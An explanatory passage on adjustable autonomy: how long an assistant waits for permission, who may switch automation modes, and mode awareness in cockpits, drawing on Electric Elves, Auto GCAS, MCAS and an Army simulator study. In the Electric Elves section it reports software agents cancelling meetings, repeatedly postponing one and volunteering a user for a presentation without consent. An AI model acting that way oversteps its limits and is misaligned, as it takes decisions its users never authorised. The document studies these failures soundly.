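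Suppose replies take 20 seconds on average and follow an exponential distribution, so that h stays at 1/20, or 0.05, however long the assistant has waited. The person's decision is worth 10 points more than the assistant's, and the delay costs W = 0.01T². Then W′ = 0.02T, and the condition becomes 0.05 × 10 = 0.02T, so T is 25 seconds. Other waiting times do worse:

| Longest wait | Chance of a reply | Expected cost of delay | Gain over acting at once |
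|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 22% | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 25 seconds | 71% | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 60 seconds | 95% | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| No limit | 100% | 8.0 | 2.0 |

The best wait is shorter for people who reply slowly, which may seem backwards. Each second of waiting is less likely to bring an answer from them, so if the average reply takes 40 seconds instead of 20, the best wait falls from 25 seconds to 12.5. The best wait is also shorter if the person may have left, because each silent second makes it more likely that nobody is there. With a 30% chance that the person has left, the best wait in the example falls to about 14 seconds.

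How the harm from delay grows over time matters as much as its size. If each second of delay does the same harm and h is constant, the comparison never changes, so the assistant should either wait indefinitely or not ask at all. Scerri and colleagues prove a more general form of this result. A time limit becomes useful when each further second does more harm than the last, or when a reply becomes less likely as time passes.

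The controllers who rejected CODA's five-second veto window were disputing the value of T. Designers can use the condition to choose T if they measure how quickly controllers respond in busy traffic and can quantify the harm from each second of delay.

### Buying more time

In the example, suppose the 25 seconds run out and the assistant can postpone the event, which resets the penalty for further delay to its starting level. The person is as likely to reply in the next 25 seconds as in the first 25, so another round of waiting is again worth 4.3 points more than acting. Postponing is therefore better than acting if the penalty for postponing is less than 4.3 points.

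But 25 seconds later the assistant faces the same choice with the same numbers, and postpones again. If the penalty for postponing never rises, this continues until somebody answers. Each postponement looks reasonable by itself, though anyone watching the whole series would have stopped it. The assistant therefore needs a penalty that rises with each postponement, or it has to plan the whole series and consider one long postponement instead of several short ones.

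Scerri and colleagues show that postponing is most useful when the chance of a reply is moderate, because a person who almost never replies won't use the extra time and one who replies quickly doesn't need it. They also generated random problems with 3 to 25 possible decision-makers. In 70% of these, the best strategy handed over control more than once. When delay did little harm, it was usually best to leave the decision with the most capable decision-maker. When delay did a lot of harm, it was usually best to give that decision-maker a short time and then let the assistant act. Longer strategies were useful mainly between these extremes.

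### The Electric Elves

Scerri and colleagues developed this theory after their office assistant went wrong. In the Electric Elves project at the University of Southern California, each member of a research group had a software agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations, order lunch and track the user's location.

The first version learned from examples. It recorded what each user chose and whether the user wanted Friday to make such choices alone in future, then fitted one decision tree to each kind of answer. When the rules told Friday to ask, it waited indefinitely, and people turned up to meetings and sat there while it waited. The researchers then let Friday act if the user hadn't replied in five minutes. They describe four failures after that:

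1. One Friday cancelled its user's meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its examples.
2. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
3. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was following a learned rule correctly, but the rule took no account of the nuisance to everyone else.
4. A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give, again after too few examples and a time limit that had run out.

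The fixed five-minute limit did not suit how quickly people replied. Users took about five minutes on average to reply at their workstations, an hour on a handheld device, and two days to decide about a presentation. If reply times are exponentially distributed, 63% of workstation replies arrive within five minutes, but only 8% of handheld replies do. Friday therefore acted without an answer most often when its user was away from the office, where it also had the least information about what the user was doing.

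The replacement used a Markov decision process, a method for planning a series of actions when their results are uncertain. For each meeting it distinguished 2,800 situations, defined by factors such as the user's location, the time left and earlier postponements. It computed the best action in each, taking into account harm to the other participants as well as to the user. Cancelling a meeting by mistake now carried a high penalty, so Friday asked before cancelling. The penalty for postponing rose each time and was infinite for the fourth postponement, which ruled it out.

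The model's values show why no single strategy would suit every meeting. For a small meeting in which the user was in the office and expected to participate actively, acting at once was worth 14.8, asking and then acting 41.9, and asking and waiting indefinitely −277. For a large meeting in which the user would only listen and was away from the department, asking and then acting was worth 14.6, the same as acting at once.

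Friday asked most often when postponing a meeting would do a moderate amount of harm. When postponing would do little harm, it could postpone without asking, and when postponing would do a great deal of harm, it could confidently leave the meeting where it was. A designer who raises the penalty for an error may therefore get fewer questions rather than more.

Ten people used the new version between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were moved or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes by itself. Scerri and colleagues report that none of the four failures happened again. The remaining mistakes were mostly minor, such as asking a few minutes too early. This is good evidence that the new version avoided the known failures, but weaker evidence that its everyday choices were right, since the researchers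 were among the users and had no independent measure of the best choice.

The full model turned out to be unnecessary for one of Friday's tasks, running auctions to choose the next presenter at research meetings. The costs and the pattern of bids hardly varied, and three lines of code that waited for the group's leader and then acted closed the auctions within a few hours of when the full model did.

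Users also wanted rules that no calculation could override. Some barred Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others barred it from acting without asking in certain situations. These operating limits also made planning easier. Ten of them together removed 1,180 of the 2,760 situations in the version the researchers tested.

The assistant also changed its users' habits. Some came to meetings a minute or two early so that Friday would not judge them late and postpone the meeting. Some disliked having their location on a web page. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) looked back at the project in *Electric Elves* and drew lessons about adjustable autonomy and also about privacy and social norms, neither of which had a term in the expected-value model.

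### Learning where the assistant is competent

Uₐ, the value of the assistant's own decision, is hard to know before anyone has used the assistant. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes how a robot or self-driving car can learn this value from how people respond. Its example has four levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, a person performs the action. At the second, the system asks for approval before acting, which is advisory mode. At the third, it acts while a person watches and can override it, which is automatic mode. At the highest level, it acts unsupervised, which is outside the three modes.

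An autonomy profile lists the levels of autonomy the system may use for each action in each situation. A car might start with permission to drive itself only on motorways, in daylight and clear weather. The system records when people approve, refuse, override or don't respond, and estimates how likely each is. It then plans how to reach its goal with the lowest total penalty, including a penalty for taking up people's time.

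Suppose that each request for approval takes 3 points of a person's effort, while watching the system act takes 1 point, plus 10 for each override. If q is the chance of an override and refusals take no extra effort, watching takes less effort on average when 1 + 10q is below 3, or q is below 0.2. The system has to try the higher level, where it acts without asking, to measure q, because a person may approve a plan and then override it once they see it carried out.

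Trying a new level is risky, so Basich and colleagues require a person's permission before the system uses one that its profile doesn't yet allow, an approach they call gated exploration. They recommend a strict starting profile where failure would be serious and a looser one elsewhere. A profile that is too strict may rule out the best plan, while one with no restrictions makes learning slower and more dangerous. They report benefits in simulated delivery and driving tasks, and they also connected the system to a prototype self-driving car.

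The weak point is that the system treats a lack of overrides as evidence of competence. Basich and colleagues define a system's true competence, informally, as the highest level of autonomy it can handle without overrides. That works if the person supervising it notices every mistake. A person with automation bias overrides too rarely, so the system overestimates its competence and requests more autonomy, which leaves even fewer checks on its work. To prevent this, someone has to score a sample of the actions that nobody overrode.

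### Learning to defer

Learning to defer is a related method that uses past cases instead of trial runs. Developers collect cases with a known right answer and a record of what a person decided. They then train the assistant together with a rule that sends some cases to the person. The assistant should pass a case on when

P(person is right) − c > P(assistant is right)

where both probabilities depend on the case, and c is the cost of the person's time, in the same units.

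This differs from the common practice of passing on every case where the assistant's confidence is low. Suppose an assistant and a doctor read two kinds of scan, with 100 of each:

| Kind of scan | Assistant right | Doctor right | Confidence rule sends it to | Learned rule sends it to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 70% | 60% | Doctor | Assistant |
| Sharp but unusual | 90% | 97% | Assistant | Doctor |

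A rule that passes every scan below 80% confidence to the doctor gets 60 + 90 = 150 scans right, fewer than the doctor alone (157) or the assistant alone (160). Low confidence shows only that a scan is hard for the assistant, and a blurred scan is hard for the doctor too. If c is close to zero, the learned rule gets 70 + 97 = 167 right.

The method needs the doctor's decisions on all kinds of cases, including those the assistant will later handle alone. The figures may not apply to another doctor, or to the same doctor once the assistant takes the routine scans and leaves only the unusual ones. Upgrading the assistant changes its column of data, so developers have to fit the rule again.

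### If the probabilities are wrong

All these calculations assume that the probability they start from is calibrated. An assistant is calibrated if the user wants the action in 90% of the cases where it gives a probability of 90%, and likewise for every other probability.

An error in the assistant's probability matters only if it puts the reported figure on the wrong side of a threshold. With the earlier thresholds of 0.22 and 0.86, an assistant that reports 90% when the true figure is 70% will act. Acting is worth 30 × 0.7 − 20 = 1 point, while asking would have been worth 4.3. If it reports 50% instead, it loses nothing, because asking is the right choice at both 50% and 70%.

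Checking for such errors takes a lot of data. A designer needs about 200 cases in which the assistant reported 90% to distinguish a true rate of 90% from one of 86% with reasonable confidence. Friday's first version cancelled meetings based on far less data.

An assistant's average accuracy can also hide poor accuracy on some cases. An assistant could be right 98% of the time on four-fifths of its cases and 58% on the rest, perhaps those involving a new member of staff. Its overall rate would be 90%, as reported, but on the second group, acting would lose 2.6 points on average, while asking would gain 3.2. Designers need to check calibration separately for users and situations where accuracy is likely to differ.

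Acting also makes the assistant's estimates harder to check later. LookOut kept learning by recording whether the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message. Once the assistant opens the calendar itself, it can no longer observe whether the user would have done so. One remedy is to ask occasionally even when p is above the threshold for acting. At p = 0.9, acting is worth 7 points and asking 6.1, so asking in one such case out of twenty lowers the average by less than 0.05 points per case, a small loss for checking whether the 90% estimate is still accurate.

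### If the costs are guesses

The value of −20 for an unwanted action is arbitrary, and designers of real systems often have little more basis for the values they choose. If the right value is −40, the threshold for acting rises from 0.86 to 0.93. If it is −10, the threshold falls to 0.73. An assistant that is usually either very sure or very unsure will behave much the same under all three values, but one whose estimates cluster around 0.8 will usually act at −10 and usually not act at −20 or −40.

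Scerri and colleagues tested this by varying the costs in Friday's model one at a time. Small changes made little difference around the values they had chosen, but some made a large difference elsewhere. The results were least stable when they varied the value of holding a meeting without the user. This kind of test can identify which costs need to be set more carefully, though it can't show that the costs are right.

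LookOut let users specify how bad each outcome would be or simply choose the two thresholds. Choosing a threshold is easier, but it implies a judgment about how bad the outcomes are. In the example, a user who raises the threshold for acting to 0.95 is treating an unwanted action as a loss of 59 points instead of 20. Some users might reconsider if they saw that figure. It also helps to ask who is affected, because a user who dislikes interruptions may tell Friday to stop asking and leave the people in the meeting room to deal with the consequences.

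### If questions change the person

The least realistic assumption is that people answer equally well however often the assistant asks. Scerri and colleagues assume that users' replies are correct, which is reasonable when the question is whether someone will come to a meeting, but less so when it is whether a scan shows a tumour. They also treat each decision in isolation, though they acknowledge that a user given many decisions is less likely to reply promptly to any of them.

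Suppose a second assistant in the waiting-time example also starts asking questions, and the average reply time doubles to 40 seconds. The best wait falls to 12.5 seconds, and the chance of a reply in that time falls from 71% to 27%. Each assistant has calculated correctly for its own question, but neither accounts for the delay it causes the other. A shared limit on questions, or a penalty per question that rises with the number already waiting, would make them account for it.

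Users who are asked often may also answer less carefully. An unneeded question has a value of −2 only if the user always refuses an unwanted action. If the user approves 40% of unwanted actions without checking them properly, each of those approvals scores −22, and the average falls to −10. Asking then beats silence only above 0.59, and acting beats asking above 0.77. A less careful user therefore gets fewer questions, and the assistant acts alone in some cases where it used to ask, which an operator would probably not expect.

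Hajnorouzi and colleagues do not rely on averages, but their safety guarantee for the simulated driver holds only while the driver behaves as the learned model allows. They propose running the automation's strategy against the full simulation and correcting the model wherever it fails, though they had not yet done this in their driving example. With real operators, someone would have to repeat the check while the system is in use, because a model fitted to people who get five questions an hour may not describe how they behave when they get thirty.

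## Who may change the mode

Switching authority is the right to change the mode. Someone must hold this right even when a calculation can identify the best moment to switch. It is separate from authority over the task, which is the right to choose and carry out the actions. A driver who turns on cruise control uses switching authority to give the car authority over its speed. The operator and the machine can also share switching authority, or an outsider can hold it, as the US Air Force did when it withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire.

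Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, distinguishes sharing control from trading it. When control is shared, the person and the machine perform a function together, as with power steering. When it is traded, only one of them performs the function at a time, so someone must decide when to hand it over. Human-centred automation, a widely accepted principle of aviation design, gives the human final authority. A machine that takes over a function on its own judgement violates that principle, at least temporarily.

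Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, point out that people may blame an operator for an accident that left almost no time to react, merely because the operator formally had all the authority. That is a reason to let the machine act when time is that short. But an operator who cannot refuse a mode change can hardly be held responsible for its consequences.

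### The case for letting the machine switch

The argument has three premises:

1. Operators are sometimes too slow, too busy or unconscious.
2. The machine can detect when this is so.
3. A wrong intervention does less harm than a missing one.

Accident records support the first premise. In 1995, a Boeing 757 was descending towards Cali, Colombia, when its ground-proximity warning sounded. The pilots applied full thrust at once but did not retract the speed brakes, which they had extended earlier. The aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that an automatic mechanism for retracting the brakes could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and speed brakes together.

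That operators fail on some occasions does not show that a machine would recognise those occasions. Inagaki and Sheridan examine this with a simple probability model. A car ahead brakes hard, and the driver behind does nothing. The computer must correctly judge that the situation is unsafe and that the driver is not braking. If it can only warn, the driver must also respond:

P(warning prevents accident) = P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected) × P(driver responds)

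P(automatic braking prevents accident) = P(danger detected) × P(inaction detected)

In the model, the two detection errors are independent. Automatic braking always prevents at least as many accidents as a warning, because its formula leaves out one of the warning's factors, which is at most 1. With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.8, the warning prevents 74% of accidents, and automatic braking, which leaves out the 0.8, prevents 93%.

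Automatic braking does worse than a warning in safe situations, because a false warning is annoying but sudden hard braking may cause a rear-end collision. Suppose that in a million moments of driving, 100 are dangerous ones in which the driver fails to react, and the rest are safe ones that require no braking. If the computer mistakes one safe moment in a thousand for a dangerous one, automatic braking prevents about 19 more accidents than a warning but brakes needlessly 980 times. If needless warnings do no harm, automatic braking is then worthwhile only when an accident is more than about 53 times as bad as a needless braking. If the computer mistakes one safe moment in ten thousand, an accident has to be only about 5 times as bad.

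The third premise therefore depends on how rare the danger is and how often the detector is wrong. It can be true of one system but not of another that does the same job with a less accurate detector.

The computer can reduce its errors by waiting for more information. A late warning leaves the driver less time to respond, but automatic braking doesn't have to allow for human reaction time, so it can wait until the danger is almost certain. Automatic braking has this advantage over a warning even if the computer is no smarter than the driver.

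Sometimes the driver is about to do something dangerous, such as moving into the path of a faster car. Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish hard protection, in which the car ignores the steering input for a while, from soft protection, in which the wheel stiffens but the driver can still turn it with extra force. Soft protection lets drivers continue if they have seen something the sensors missed, but drivers who are mistaken can also override it if they turn the wheel hard enough.

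Inagaki maintains that settling who should have authority takes mathematical models, simulations and experiments, not just qualitative discussion. Aborted take-offs show how a model can change the answer. Pilots are normally fully responsible for deciding whether to stop after an engine fails. Beyond a decision speed, V1, they should continue, because the aircraft may no longer be able to stop on the runway. Well below V1, they have time to judge what has happened. Close to V1, an aircraft moving at 70 metres a second covers 140 metres in the two seconds a pilot might need to recognise the failure and decide. Some crews abort when they should have continued, and run off the end of the runway.

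According to a probability analysis of this take-off decision, authority should pass between the pilot and the automation as circumstances change, rather than always resting with one of them. Who should decide can change within a single take-off.

Airliners already delay some warnings to the crew during take-off. If an engine catches fire, the fire bell may stay silent until, for example, the aircraft reaches 400 feet or 25 seconds have passed since V1. The pilots don't approve the delay each time, but it follows a fixed rule that they can learn beforehand.

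### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Fighter aircraft provide the clearest case for letting the machine change the mode itself. Pilots sometimes black out, become disoriented, or concentrate so hard on a target that they fly into the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) combines the aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity without waiting for the pilot's approval, though the pilot can override it.

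Air Combat Command describes a student pilot who passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 was less than four seconds from hitting the ground when the system rolled it upright and put it into a climb. Because he was unconscious, he could not have responded to a request for consent.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, gave an earlier count of 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, the most recent in July 2020. The two organisations developed the system together, so neither is disinterested, but the benefit is easy to see when a pilot is unconscious in a dive. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. This is a developer's estimate and deserves more caution than the counts of pilots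 and aircraft saved.

The designers could learn from a long record of failed warnings. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at AFRL, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the F-16 had received six manual warning systems, yet its accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Warnings could not help incapacitated pilots. They also came too early and annoyed other pilots, who ignored them or switched the systems off.

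The design paper, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, gives preventing nuisance warnings a higher priority than recovering the aircraft, because nuisance warnings can lead pilots to switch the system off. If a system could prevent 98% of crashes but a third of pilots disabled it, it would prevent about 65%. A system that intervened less readily and prevented 90%, but stayed on in every aircraft, would save more lives.

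Acting at the last instant limits nuisance activations, because a pilot who is flying low on purpose will normally have pulled up by then. It also means the system needs only a reliable prediction that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It doesn't need to know why the pilot has failed to act, so it requires no electrodes or estimate of workload. This makes the second premise much easier to satisfy than for CODA, which has to infer a controller's mental state from noisy signals and has no equally clear point at which help becomes necessary.

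The MCAS software on Boeing's 737 MAX could automatically push the nose down if sensors indicated that it was too high. *Employee Grievance Redressal and Corporate Ethics* recounts that investigators linked MCAS to two crashes in which it apparently kept commanding descent because of false sensor data. Pilots could override it with manual trim or disconnect it with a cut-out switch, but the aircraft's manual did not mention MCAS.

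In the MCAS crashes, a wrong intervention was far worse than none. MCAS also acted repeatedly, whereas Auto GCAS makes a brief recovery and returns control. The comparison suggests that a machine that can change modes itself needs more than an override. Its operators have to know that it can act, a faulty sensor alone must not be enough to trigger it, and a safeguard has to stop it from repeating a mistake.

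### The case for leaving the switch to the operator

People often have information about the situation that the machine lacks. Inagaki gives the example of pilots who have prepared an automatic landing when a controller radios that strong winds require a different runway. The new runway has no equipment for automatic landing, so the pilots must disengage the autopilot and fly the approach themselves. The machine could not have detected the reason for this change from the pilots' workload or performance.

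In adaptable automation, the user decides when to change the mode. The main reasons for this approach are that people who choose when to hand over a task may stay more involved in it, and that a change they make themselves should not surprise them. Calhoun's 2022 review of the field favours adaptable automation over automation that switches itself.

Miller and Parasuraman designed the "playbook" to make such control practical. In American football, a coach calls a play by name, and every player knows what to do. Similarly, an operator in charge of several drones might call "search the valley" and leave the machine to assign the drones and plan their routes. If there is time, the operator can add that one drone must go first, or that all must avoid a village. The operator chooses what to delegate and how much of the plan to specify, instead of picking one level of automation for everything.

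Knowing the context helps only if the operator has attention to spare. A tired or overloaded operator may be a poor judge of whether they need help, and a pilot who has lost consciousness cannot judge at all. Choosing the mode also does not guarantee that operators stay engaged, because someone who hands over a task for an hour may lose track of it even if they chose freely to hand it over.

A machine that follows a simple, familiar rule can be quite predictable, as the delayed fire bell is. Operators can also forget their own settings. Hawley's account of the second Patriot shooting, in which an officer ordered launchers to ready while the batteries were in automatic mode, is evidence against the idea that human control of the mode prevents surprises.

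Managing modes also takes work, often when the operator has least time for it. Suppose a task needs ten seconds of attention every minute, and handing it over or taking it back takes four seconds each time. The two switches take eight seconds, so delegation saves effort only if the machine keeps the task for more than 48 seconds. If a busy period lasts only thirty seconds, the operator would do better to keep the task. A playbook reduces this work by letting one command change many settings, but someone has to write the plays, and an unusual situation may not match any of them.

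### The US Army experiment

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) compared the two arrangements. Twenty-four qualified US Army pilots, with an average of about 2,600 flight hours, each completed four ten-minute sessions in a desktop simulator. There was one session for each combination of two design choices, and the order varied.

The pilots had to do four tasks at once. They pressed buttons to put out warning lights within five seconds, retuned a radio when they heard their call sign, used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target, and pumped fuel to hold two draining tanks near a set level. An automatic system could take over any of these tasks. The researchers set its performance at about 80% (85% for the circle), similar to or slightly better than a beginner's, so that handing everything over would not always be the best choice.

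The system used workload scores that the researchers had calculated in advance with a modelling program, one for each of 192 combinations of task states. It did not sense the pilots' workload. During a session, the simulator looked up the scores for the preceding ten seconds and projected them five seconds ahead, using the scripted events still to come. The software selected the task whose removal would help most when the score crossed an upper threshold, and selected a task to give back when the score fell below a lower one.

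In the voluntary sessions, a switch on the screen changed colour to suggest handing over a task or taking it back, and the pilot decided. In the forced sessions, the system made the changes, and pilots could neither refuse them nor make their own. The opaque display showed only the switches. The transparent display added a panel that showed the estimated workload and the thresholds, and gave pilots some influence over how the system decided.

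The researchers measured workload, situation awareness and trust. For workload, they combined questionnaires, ratings every thirty seconds, pupil size, heart activity, task scores and the modelled workload. For situation awareness, they froze the simulation to ask pilots what was happening, what it meant and what would come next, and tracked where pilots looked. For trust, they used a questionnaire and measured how long pilots left tasks to the automation and how much they watched a task while it was automated.

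They report effects as eta squared (η²), which here is roughly the share of variation in a combined measure associated with a design choice, after excluding differences between pilots and the effects of the other choice.

| Combined measure | Voluntary against forced | Transparent against opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | No significant effect (0.07) | Reported as higher with transparent displays (0.35) |
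| Situation awareness | Higher with voluntary handovers (0.58) | Reported as lower with transparent displays (0.29) |
| Trust | Higher with voluntary handovers (0.34) | No significant effect (0.11) |

The averages behind these figures are more revealing. In this table, higher task scores are better:

| Average | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
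| Perception, 0 to 1 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension, 0 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection, 0 to 1 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Radio score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Gaze on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |
| Workload questionnaire | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |

Voluntary handovers clearly improved comprehension (η² = 0.63 for comprehension alone). But one of the comprehension questions asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round, which was easier to answer for pilots who had operated the switches themselves. Some of the gain may therefore come from pilots remembering their own actions. Perception fell slightly, so not every part of awareness improved. The radio score also improved by a large amount, which is evidence that the benefits went beyond remembering switches.

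The result for trust comes mainly from where pilots looked. They watched the automated fuel task less after voluntary handovers, but their questionnaire ratings of trust did not differ significantly. Looking less could reflect either well-founded confidence or automation bias. With a system that performs at 80%, telling the two apart would require counting the errors pilots missed.

The study found no significant effect on workload among its 24 pilots. If deciding on each suggestion was a burden, it was too small or too variable to detect with that many participants. This mildly weakens the objection that managing modes takes too much effort, for short sessions with a few on-screen switches.

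The finding on transparency is much less secure. Vogl and colleagues expected explanations to reduce workload but concluded that they increased it, because pilots had another panel to read. Only two of the individual workload measures differed significantly between displays: multitasking efficiency and the score for putting out lights. The published averages for both are better with the transparent display. Pilots' own ratings of workload barely changed. Projection is described in the text as better with opaque displays, but it was much higher with transparent ones, and only the comprehension result matches the text.

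The table of averages may contain an error, or the analysis may have reversed the direction of an effect. The researchers reversed the sign of several scores and then merged the measures into statistical components whose signs are arbitrary, so a mistake would be easy to make. They recommend opaque displays by default, with explanations available on request. Offering explanations on request seems sensible, but the contradiction between the table and the analysis should be resolved before anyone uses this study to justify removing explanations from a cockpit.

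Their other recommendation, that handovers should be voluntary except in emergencies, has better support. But the experiment only compared giving pilots the power to consent with giving them no say. It did not test a system that switches by itself and lets the operator reverse the change, as Auto GCAS does. It also doesn't show what should happen when an operator is incapacitated, because every pilot was alert and able to answer. A colour change on a switch would not have helped the student in the F-16. The simulator also timed its suggestions using advance information about events, without accounting for how each pilot was coping, so a system relying on real sensors would probably time them less well.

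### When either party may switch

Mixed-initiative control lets both the operator and the machine switch modes. The best arrangement in Montgomery's first experiment was a version of this, in which the machine detected that a person was struggling and the person judged when they were ready again.

In a disaster-response experiment, operators explored an area with a remote-controlled robot whose level of autonomy either they or an AI could change. The AI used an ordinary webcam and computer-vision software to estimate whether the operator was available to attend to the robot, and considered this when deciding whether to change the level. The researchers report that this mixed-initiative control helped operators, judging by measures of performance and workload. They also found such complex controllers hard to evaluate, which is a reason not to attribute the whole benefit to the webcam-based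 estimate.

Tracking a person's attention is most obviously useful when the machine needs to hand a task back. A robot stuck in rubble may need a person to steer it, but returning control to someone who is reading a map could make things worse. Estimates of attention can also mislead, because a person can face a screen while thinking about something else, or look away to get information the robot needs.

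When the operator and the AI can both change the mode, they can get stuck reversing each other's switches. Suppose a robot makes slow progress because its operator is carefully inspecting a damaged wall. The AI treats the slow progress as a sign of difficulty and switches to automatic mode. The operator switches back, but the AI detects slow progress again and repeats the switch. Hysteresis would not help, because the robot really is slow. The AI needs a rule that takes the operator's reversal into account, such as not attempting the same switch again for two minutes unless a new danger appears.

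### Contracts between the two extremes

Most practical systems need something between complete operator control and complete machine control. The useful options differ in what happens when the operator does not respond:

| Contract | If the operator does not respond | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The machine proposes a change and the operator consents | The mode stays the same | Help never reaches someone who can't answer |
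| The machine announces a change and the operator can veto it | The mode changes | A busy operator misses the announcement |
| The machine may only reduce its own authority | The task returns to the operator | The operator is not ready for it |
| The machine may take over only in a defined emergency | The machine acts, then returns control | The detector is wrong, or the emergency does not fit the definition |

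CODA's strongest mode applies a veto rule to individual tasks, and PACT lets pilots agree beforehand under what circumstances a level may change. Agreeing in advance lets pilots decide when they are less busy, which answers much of the objection about effort. The system still needs a rule for whether a pilot's silence at the time of the change counts as consent or refusal.

Requiring the operator's consent suits mode changes that can wait, and the army experiment gives some reason to prefer it when operators are alert. A veto is more useful when delay would do harm and the operator will probably notice the announcement.

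A rule that lets the machine only reduce its own authority prevents it from gaining power, but each reduction gives the operator more work. The machine could follow this rule and still create danger by withdrawing at the busiest moment or handing a vehicle back to a sleeping driver. How well people perform after taking over depends heavily on the time and information they get. The rule therefore needs an exception. If nobody is ready to take over, the machine should keep the task long enough to reach a safe state, if it still can.

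The emergency contract works best when the danger is easy to define, the action is brief, and waiting for consent would defeat its purpose. An imminent ground collision meets all three conditions, but a controller who seems overloaded meets none of them very well. A designer who gives the system the same switching authority in both cases is relying on its record in preventing collisions to justify its use when a controller seems overloaded.

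A system can combine contracts by asking for consent and taking over only if no answer comes before a deadline. It must treat silence differently from refusal, because a silent operator may be unconscious, while one who presses "no" is awake and has made a choice that the machine should normally accept. The hard case is a disoriented pilot who is awake but wrongly certain that the aircraft is climbing. The override in Auto GCAS lets that pilot defeat the recovery. Removing the override would save him, but it would leave every other pilot unable to stop the system if it made a mistake like the one in the 737 MAX.

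## Knowing which mode is on

The operator has to know which mode is on, regardless of who has the right to change it. Mode awareness is the ability to track a machine's current mode and anticipate what it will do next. An operator who loses it may commit a mode error, which is an action that would be right in the mode they believe is on but is wrong in the actual one. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* points out that a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input in different modes. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, add that operators of highly automated machines can also make errors of omission, failing to step in because the machine seems to be handling the task.

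Suppose a nurse wants a drug pump to adjust a patient's drip while she sees to someone else. If she walks away believing the pump is in automatic mode when it is in advisory mode, she has made a mode error. If she knows the mode but misreads the patient's blood pressure, she has misunderstood the situation. If she gets both right but switches the pump to advisory because she doubts it will adjust the drip correctly, the problem (if it is one) is mistrust. A clearer mode label would help only with the mode error.

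A label showing the current mode helps users identify it, but that might not be enough. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper, traces mode problems to three difficulties: identifying the current mode, understanding how it behaves, and predicting what comes next.

### How operators lose track

The simplest cause of mode confusion is too many modes. Sarter and Woods counted at least five ways for an airline pilot to change altitude automatically, each with its own rules. The number of possible changes between modes grows faster than the number of modes. Three modes allow six changes, and ten allow ninety. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the research organisation MITRE, describes a study by Vakil and Hansman that counted the paths through the automation logic of four Boeing airliners. The logic for mode changes was extremely complex, and the 93 pilots they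 surveyed also named these changes as the troublesome ones.

Similar displays are another cause. An Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. According to Gawron, the crew had selected a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute instead of a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, and the two settings looked much alike on the display. At 145 knots, an aircraft descending at 3.3 degrees loses about 850 feet per minute, so this one was descending roughly four times as fast as intended.

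Sometimes one control does different things in different modes. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) gives the example of a universal remote whose power button turns off the television when the user wanted to turn on the DVD player. Sarter and Woods describe a much worse case, the crash of an A320 at Bangalore in 1990. Choosing a lower altitude normally gave the autopilot a new target. But if the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target, the same action also switched on "open descent", a mode that put the engines at idle and did not apply the altitude limits programmed for the approach. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover from idle.

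The machine may also change mode without a command. An autopilot does this routinely when it reaches a target altitude, and may do it to keep the aircraft within safe limits. Early research on mode errors dealt mostly with devices such as word processors, which change mode only when the user does something. Users of these devices can avoid surprises by remembering what they did, but a pilot also has to remember what the aircraft might do by itself.

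### Sarter and Woods in the cockpit

Sarter and Woods studied the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300, a computer that can fly a programmed route with little further input. They began by sending a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 (15%) replied. Two-thirds of those agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Because so few pilots replied, those who had been surprised may be over-represented. The descriptions of particular incidents are more useful than the percentages, and include 28 reports of mode changes that the pilot had not commanded. Most often, the system switched out of the mode that holds a chosen rate of climb or descent when that rate had pushed the airspeed out of range.

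Sarter and Woods then observed ten crews learning to fly the aircraft during fifteen simulator sessions. The crews soon mastered routine procedures, but many pilots still had gaps in their understanding at the end. A pilot might correctly describe how the automatic throttle behaves in a normal take-off but be unable to apply this to an aborted one.

For the experiment, 20 pilots flew a simulated hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had airline experience on the 737-300, and six were finishing their training. The researchers planned events and questions to expose the weaknesses that the first two studies had suggested.

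| Task or question | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Abort a take-off at 40 knots | 4 said at once that they would disconnect the automatic throttle; 16 did not |
| Predict the two main mode labels during take-off | 5 expected both, 12 expected one, 3 expected neither |
| Say when the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 knew the altitude |
| Leave approach mode once it has locked on to the runway signals | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |

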